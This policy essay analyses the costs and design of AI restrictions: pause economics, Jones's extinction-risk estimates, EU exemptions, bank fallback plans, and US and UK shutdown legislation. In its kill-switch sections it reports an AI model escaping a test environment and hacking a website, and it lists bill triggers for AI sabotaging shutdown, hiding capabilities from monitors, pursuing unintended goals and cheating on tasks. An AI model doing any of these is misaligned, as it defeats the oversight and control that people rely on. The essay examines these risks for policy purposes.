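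Policymakers who wait until they can measure dependence on AI before restricting it will let some dependence form, because people learn how disruptive it would be to lose a tool mainly by using it. Nobody could have measured in 2022 how well programmers would work after losing ChatGPT, because hardly any of them had used it.

Learning by use works least well for the dangers that most worry people who want a freeze. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, or could escape human control, the first clear evidence from widespread use might be the disaster itself. Gans is mainly concerned about lesser harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity.

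His argument also applies less to a freeze than to limits on adoption, because people would keep learning from existing models during a freeze. They wouldn't learn directly about models nobody had trained, but they might discover problems a stronger model would share. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for restrictions on new capabilities than for rules that keep firms from using the models they already have.

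### A limit that changes with the evidence

A government can slow the spread of a technology without stopping it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology, which it can't reverse, and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may also care too little about harm to others or gain more than its share of the benefits.

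One proposal is to cap how far an AI company can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might let the largest training run double in size each year but allow no increase after a worrying test result. This resembles the limits that Altman and Brockman proposed.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case result than the cap when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The cap stops the company from going too fast. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it does so to avoid being stuck with a technology that might prove harmful, and society benefits from that caution too.

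They also prove that, under their assumptions, this is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This seems to only partly answer the worry that governments will back down as dependence grows, because the regulator in their proof cares only about the public's welfare and can enforce any cap it sets. A real regulator may face lobbying and foreign companies outside its control.

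Another approach is to test a model before anyone depends on it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would either allow public release or withdraw the model. They find that a tax on harm can't do as well, because the regulator can't observe what developers believe about the risks. If the trial is small, withdrawing the model causes little disruption.

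### Too costly compared with what?

The two-period example assumes a harm of 80. To decide whether a restriction is too expensive, a government also needs to estimate the harm it would prevent. The economist Charles Jones has tried to put human extinction and economic growth on the same scale.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. It is worth running for another year as long as:

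annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life < annual growth

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, which is about six years of consumption at the average of about $40,000 per person. A 1% annual risk then offsets the benefit of 6% growth, and running the AI is worthwhile, but a 2% risk offsets the benefit of 12% growth, so people should shut it down immediately.

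At a 1% risk, they should still stop eventually, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years to run the AI at 1% annual risk | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
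|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the two risk figures. Anyone who can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk can't use his first row to choose between 40 years of rapid growth and an immediate stop.

His results become much more favourable to AI if it also helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption, and they directly offset the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The drugs that a freeze might delay therefore matter more than their share of the economy suggests. Poorer people would also have reason to accept more risk, because they gain more from growth.

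*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds the possibility of economic growth without advanced AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since stopping AI no longer means giving up all growth.

Jones's rule also applies to the earlier estimate that new models add one percentage point to annual growth. Dividing 1% by 6 gives about 0.17%, so a freeze that eliminated the extinction risk from developing new models would be worthwhile if that risk were above about 0.17% a year. If a freeze removed only half the risk, the threshold would be about 0.33%.

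In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what safety is worth. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This doesn't mean anyone would sell their life for that sum, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

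At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that this response was the right size.

His main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which money could eliminate. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 2%, the best spending rate rises to 23.2%. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%.

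Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. None of these figures gives weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

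According to Platypus Economics, Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, but he wrote both papers before he moved.

Jones's estimates concern spending on safety, but they can also be used to judge a restriction on AI. He values removing the whole 1% risk at about 1.2 years of output. By that measure, the most expensive two-year freeze in the earlier calculation, which cost 22% of a year's output, would be worth its cost if it removed about 0.18 percentage points of risk. A withdrawal costing 3.4% of a year's output would need to remove only about 0.03 points.

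If researchers learned nothing useful during a freeze, it might only postpone the danger, but the delay would still have some value. At $250,000 per year of life, delaying a 1% chance of extinction by two years is worth about $5,000 per person, or 6% of a year's output. That is more than the 2% to 4% cost of a freeze if developers catch up within two years after it ends, but far less than the 22% cost if they never catch up.

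## Rules that lower the cost of restricting AI

A restriction that costs half as much has to prevent only half as much harm to be worthwhile. Governments that can't agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore still work on lowering the cost of restricting it. That cost depends largely on what a rule covers, how much time users have to adapt, and whether they prepared beforehand.

### Stopping training but not use

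To enforce a ban on training above a set amount of computing power, Barnett wants states to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory so that none go elsewhere. Developers could still do small training runs and train models for narrow and safe purposes, and people could keep using existing models.

The plan needs equipment that can distinguish training from inference without revealing too much about what customers are doing. Barnett describes current methods as early work that still has to be made robust to attacks by states. Research on these methods could do a lot to keep the economic cost of a freeze low, because states that distrust the monitoring may switch off the chips.

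The threshold also weakens over time because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model now needs 100 times as much computing power as the threshold allows. Developers could legally train one after a little over four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months at the fast rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research on algorithms. Barnett thinks they would need some research restrictions to hold back progress for more than a few months.

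Once a dangerous model exists, its use has to be controlled as well, and Barnett suggests two ways to do this. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, and leave everything else alone. The bank's document checks would continue, but monitors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which accounts for much of what businesses buy. Alternatively, chips could be restricted to approved models, so the bank would have to switch if its model was not on the list. Either way, inspectors would also have to check clusters of only a few chips.

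Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or could be modified to do so. If Amodei was right in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, some existing models may already be close to meeting that definition. Leaving all existing models in use would then no longer be safe by Barnett's standard.

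Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power from large data centres, where inspectors can find the chips. This would make a restriction easier to enforce, but it could also make firms more dependent by leaving them with less to fall back on. A firm with its own chips can run an open-weight model that nobody can switch off remotely, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski recommend local computers to smaller countries.

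### Deadlines and exemptions for existing systems

Exempting systems already in use is a common way to make a new rule cheaper. Article 111 of the EU's AI Act does this, with different terms for different systems. These were the terms when the EU adopted the Act in 2024:

| Type of system | Exempt if on the market or in use before | What its provider or user must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Comply by August 2027 |
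| High-risk systems for private users | August 2026 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | August 2026 | Comply by August 2030 |
| Parts of the EU's large border, asylum and criminal-record databases | August 2027 | Comply by the end of 2030 |

The Act gives no such exemption for practices it bans, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Companies had to stop these practices by February 2025, even if their systems were years old.

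The exemption for private users saves money because a bank with a working credit-scoring system doesn't have to rebuild it or pay for a new assessment. But it gives firms a reason to deploy before the rule applies. Suppose a bank plans to launch a system four months after the deadline. Compliance would cost €400,000, while rushing to launch before the deadline would cost an extra €150,000. With a permanent exemption, the bank saves €250,000 by rushing. If it had to comply two years later, the exemption would only postpone the €400,000. At a discount rate of 10%, that delay is worth about €69,000, which is less than the cost of rushing, so the bank would do better to launch on its original schedule.

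When the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, it also proposed a later cutoff date for the exemption, which would give firms longer to qualify. According to the proposal, a company that has put just one unit of a system on the market before that date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements.

Companies respond to such deadlines. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that US sales of heavy trucks jumped just before stricter exhaust standards took effect in 2007 and slumped afterwards. An AI developer that expects a freeze has a similar reason to finish training its next model early, perhaps with less testing. Barnett warns that governments might also stockpile chips before a ban. Announcing a freeze could therefore speed up AI development before the freeze begins.

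A government could discourage firms from rushing to adopt AI before a restriction takes effect by exempting only systems that were in use when it announced the rule. Firms that signed contracts between the announcement and the final law would complain, with some reason, that they couldn't know what the law would say. An exemption that expires is easier to defend and still removes most of the reward for rushing.

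The phrase "unless the design changes significantly" could also discourage upgrades. US clean-air law exempted old power plants from strict standards unless their owners made major changes, which gave the owners a reason to keep running old plants without upgrading them. If replacing the language model inside a credit-scoring system counts as a significant change, a bank might keep an outdated model for years to preserve its exemption. The bank would then depend less on frontier models but more on the developer's willingness to keep supplying the old one.

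Phase-outs have the opposite weakness, because the deadline applies to everyone but some users can't meet it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries banned most uses of the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005. Farmers who had no workable alternative could apply for exemptions, which governments reviewed regularly. In the United States, these exemptions fell from about 37% of the 1991 baseline in 2005 to less than 1% by 2016. A similar rule for AI could give most users a few months to replace a model and let operators of hard-to-replace systems, such as Maven, apply for more time if they showed progress. Such a rule would be a poor fit for a model that was already helping people carry out attacks.

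### Exit plans for banks

A firm that has planned how to replace a model needs less notice before losing access to it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to prepare for losing their technology suppliers. If an outside service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house.

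Before signing a contract for such a service, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must also record its answer in a register that supervisors can inspect, using categories from easily substitutable to not substitutable. Financial supervisors lack much the same information about AI models. However, the firm makes the assessment itself, and it may think a model is easy to replace because it has never tried.

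DORA also requires contracts for important services to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves. This helps if a bank has a dispute with its supplier, but it would not have helped a European bank using Fable 5 in June 2026, because no contract could override the US order.

Some suppliers serve so many banks that supervisors want to oversee them directly. European authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The 19 suppliers on it included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

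Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", companies whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A company designated by the Treasury must test whether it can keep its services going in a severe disruption and prepare to end them in an orderly way. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies.

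Another British rule may be more useful when a government withdraws a model. Banks must decide how long each important service, such as making payments, could be down before the outage caused intolerable harm, and show that they could restore the service within that time. Because the rule focuses on the service, a bank has to consider how it would make payments without the model, whatever the reason for losing it.

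### Several suppliers and manual fallback

The simplest way to prepare is to keep a second supplier's model connected and tested, as some firms do and as the Pentagon did by moving to several companies' models. But programmers then have to test every change twice, two suppliers handle the firm's data, and neither gets enough business to offer its best discount.

Suppose a bank pays $60,000 a year to keep a second model ready. Without it, losing the main supplier would disrupt lending for two months and cost $2 million. The second model is worth paying for if the chance of losing the main supplier is above 3% a year.

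That calculation assumes that the second supplier's model would still be available when the first is not. If half the risk comes from rules that would cover both suppliers, the second model helps with only the other half, and the total risk has to exceed 6% a year before the second model is worth the money. To prepare for a rule that withdrew every frontier model, the bank would need a different kind of substitute, such as an older model, a narrow one or people.

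People are the only substitute that would still work in a general shutdown. Say the bank once had 20 employees who each checked 50 loan applications a week. If it kept four of them and then lost the AI, they could check 200 of the usual 1,000, enough for customers about to buy a house but not for everyone. If each trained four recruits, the department would be back to its old size. Keeping the four would cost $240,000 a year at $60,000 each, a fifth of what the bank would save by cutting all 20 jobs. In normal weeks they could check samples of the AI's work, which would keep up their skills and show how often the AI makes mistakes.

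Firms also need to rehearse working without AI. A bank could turn off its model for one day each quarter and see what stops. It might find that the fraud software it bought from another company uses the same model, or that nobody can find the old instructions for doing the work without it. Airlines face a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover from trouble.

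Requiring a manual fallback makes most sense where an interruption would quickly harm other people, as in payments, hospital care or the dispatch of essential goods. Without a rule, firms providing these services will probably spend too little on fallback, because patients and customers would bear part of the loss. Firms that use the same model may even have a political reason not to prepare, since a government will hesitate to withdraw something nobody can replace. Requiring manual fallback for everything, however, would cancel much of the benefit of AI.

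### The AI Kill Switch Act

The other designs mostly assume that a government has months to act. In an emergency, it would need the power to stop a model the same day. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), gives two incidents as reasons for the bill. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the other, the government had to use an export law to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

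A 13 July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that sell access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off particular users and shut the system down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft lists four kinds, all outside structured testing:

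- The system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

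Taken literally, the last item is so broad that it could cover a coding agent that cheats on a task. The trigger is otherwise narrow. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident, and a weakness that has been discovered but not exploited does not clearly count. The bill might therefore not have authorised the Fable 5 order, even though its sponsors cite that case. It is also unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's escape would count, since it began in a test but did not stay there.

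The company's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could mean suspending one account or shutting down the whole system. A company that disobeyed an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

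The draft gives essential services little firm protection. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary must consider both the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated set of measures, including moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat these requirements. It requires the order to fit the incident but doesn't explicitly require the Secretary to weigh the damage the order itself would do. Companies would have to tell users about an order as far as practicable, but the draft sets no minimum notice and offers users no compensation.

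A mistaken shutdown order would be easier to reverse because the company must preserve the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training and needs to run. If the Secretary later lifted the order, the company could restart the same model. However, a shutdown order could do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The bill has to pass both houses before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

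### Britain's proposed shutdown powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause on *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament) as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It was grouped with other proposals for debate in the House of Commons on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version in the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

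Under either version, the government could make regulations that let a minister shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems. The failure would also have to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. This test is stricter than the American bill's test for a loss-of-control scenario, but the minister could act before the worst damage happened.

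The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. In the Lords version, operators who failed to meet duties under the regulations, such as installing the necessary equipment, could face up to two years in prison. Sobel's version would let the High Court vary or cancel requirements and order compensation, which the American draft lacks.

Neither version makes good use of its emergency exercises, which would require data centres to practise receiving and carrying out a shutdown order but would not require hospitals to practise working without the data centre. Shutting down a whole data centre could also stop services unrelated to the dangerous system, such as payroll or patient records, if they run in the same building.

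The government proposed a different power in September, set out in the *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would let a minister order organisations involved in essential services to stop using a particular supplier whose products posed a risk to national security. The power is general and not written specifically for AI, but it could reach an AI supplier. It gives much more attention to cost:

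| | US AI Kill Switch Act, draft | Sobel's shutdown clause | UK government's supplier orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The company supplying the AI | The data centre | The organisation using the supplier |
| When the power applies | After an incident | When an AI-related failure poses a catastrophic risk | When using a supplier creates or could create a national security risk |
| Limit on the order | Proportionate to the incident | No proportionality test | Necessary and proportionate to its aim |
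| Time to adapt | No set period | No set period | A reasonable period, stated in the order |

The minister would normally have to consult the supplier and the organisation before giving a supplier order. This process resembles the way Britain removed Huawei's equipment. It suits a supplier that may become a threat over several years, but would probably be too slow for a model that was already attacking hospitals.

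In September the Cabinet Office rejected the shutdown power. *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a BBC report in which a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. This objection is good if a model is attacking British systems from abroad, but weaker if the dangerous system is an agent running inside a British hospital's network, where cutting off its access could limit the damage.

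The government has moved closer to regulation since then. In October it said it would consider strengthening the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). A new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). The bill still faced a major vote in late November (Martin, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

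### When a shutdown could do more harm than the incident

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (TechRadar), an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a shutdown could do more damage than the problem it was meant to contain. A large organisation may run thousands of connected models and agents, so turning them all off to stop one would halt much of the organisation's other work. The article recommends tracking which passwords and systems each agent can access, so that staff can cut off a single agent.

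This is a strong argument against shutting down everything, but the American bill also allows much smaller steps, including suspending one account. Cutting off a single agent helps less when the fault is in the model itself, because every other agent running on it may behave the same way.

Withdrawing even one model can be expensive compared with the incidents the bill covers. The earlier estimate of $1.5 billion for the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 is about $83 million a day, so a two-day shutdown could cost more than the $100 million of damage that would trigger the Secretary's power. The shutdown could still be justified, because the first $100 million is already lost and the order should be judged by how much further harm it would prevent. The draft doesn't tell the Secretary to estimate that harm.

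The cheapest protection is probably the one the bill mentions, an earlier version of the model. Opus 4.8 served this purpose for most customers who lost Fable 5. A law could require developers to keep each model's predecessor ready for a year. Storage would cost little, since the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, but engineers would have to keep testing the old version. The predecessor might also have the same flaw that caused the emergency.

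The government could list in advance the users whose services can't fall back on an older model, and let them keep access for a few more weeks under close supervision. A hospital could then keep using a model that officials had withdrawn because criminals were misusing it. The exception would make little sense if the model itself were trying to escape human control, because the hospital's copy could be as dangerous as any other.
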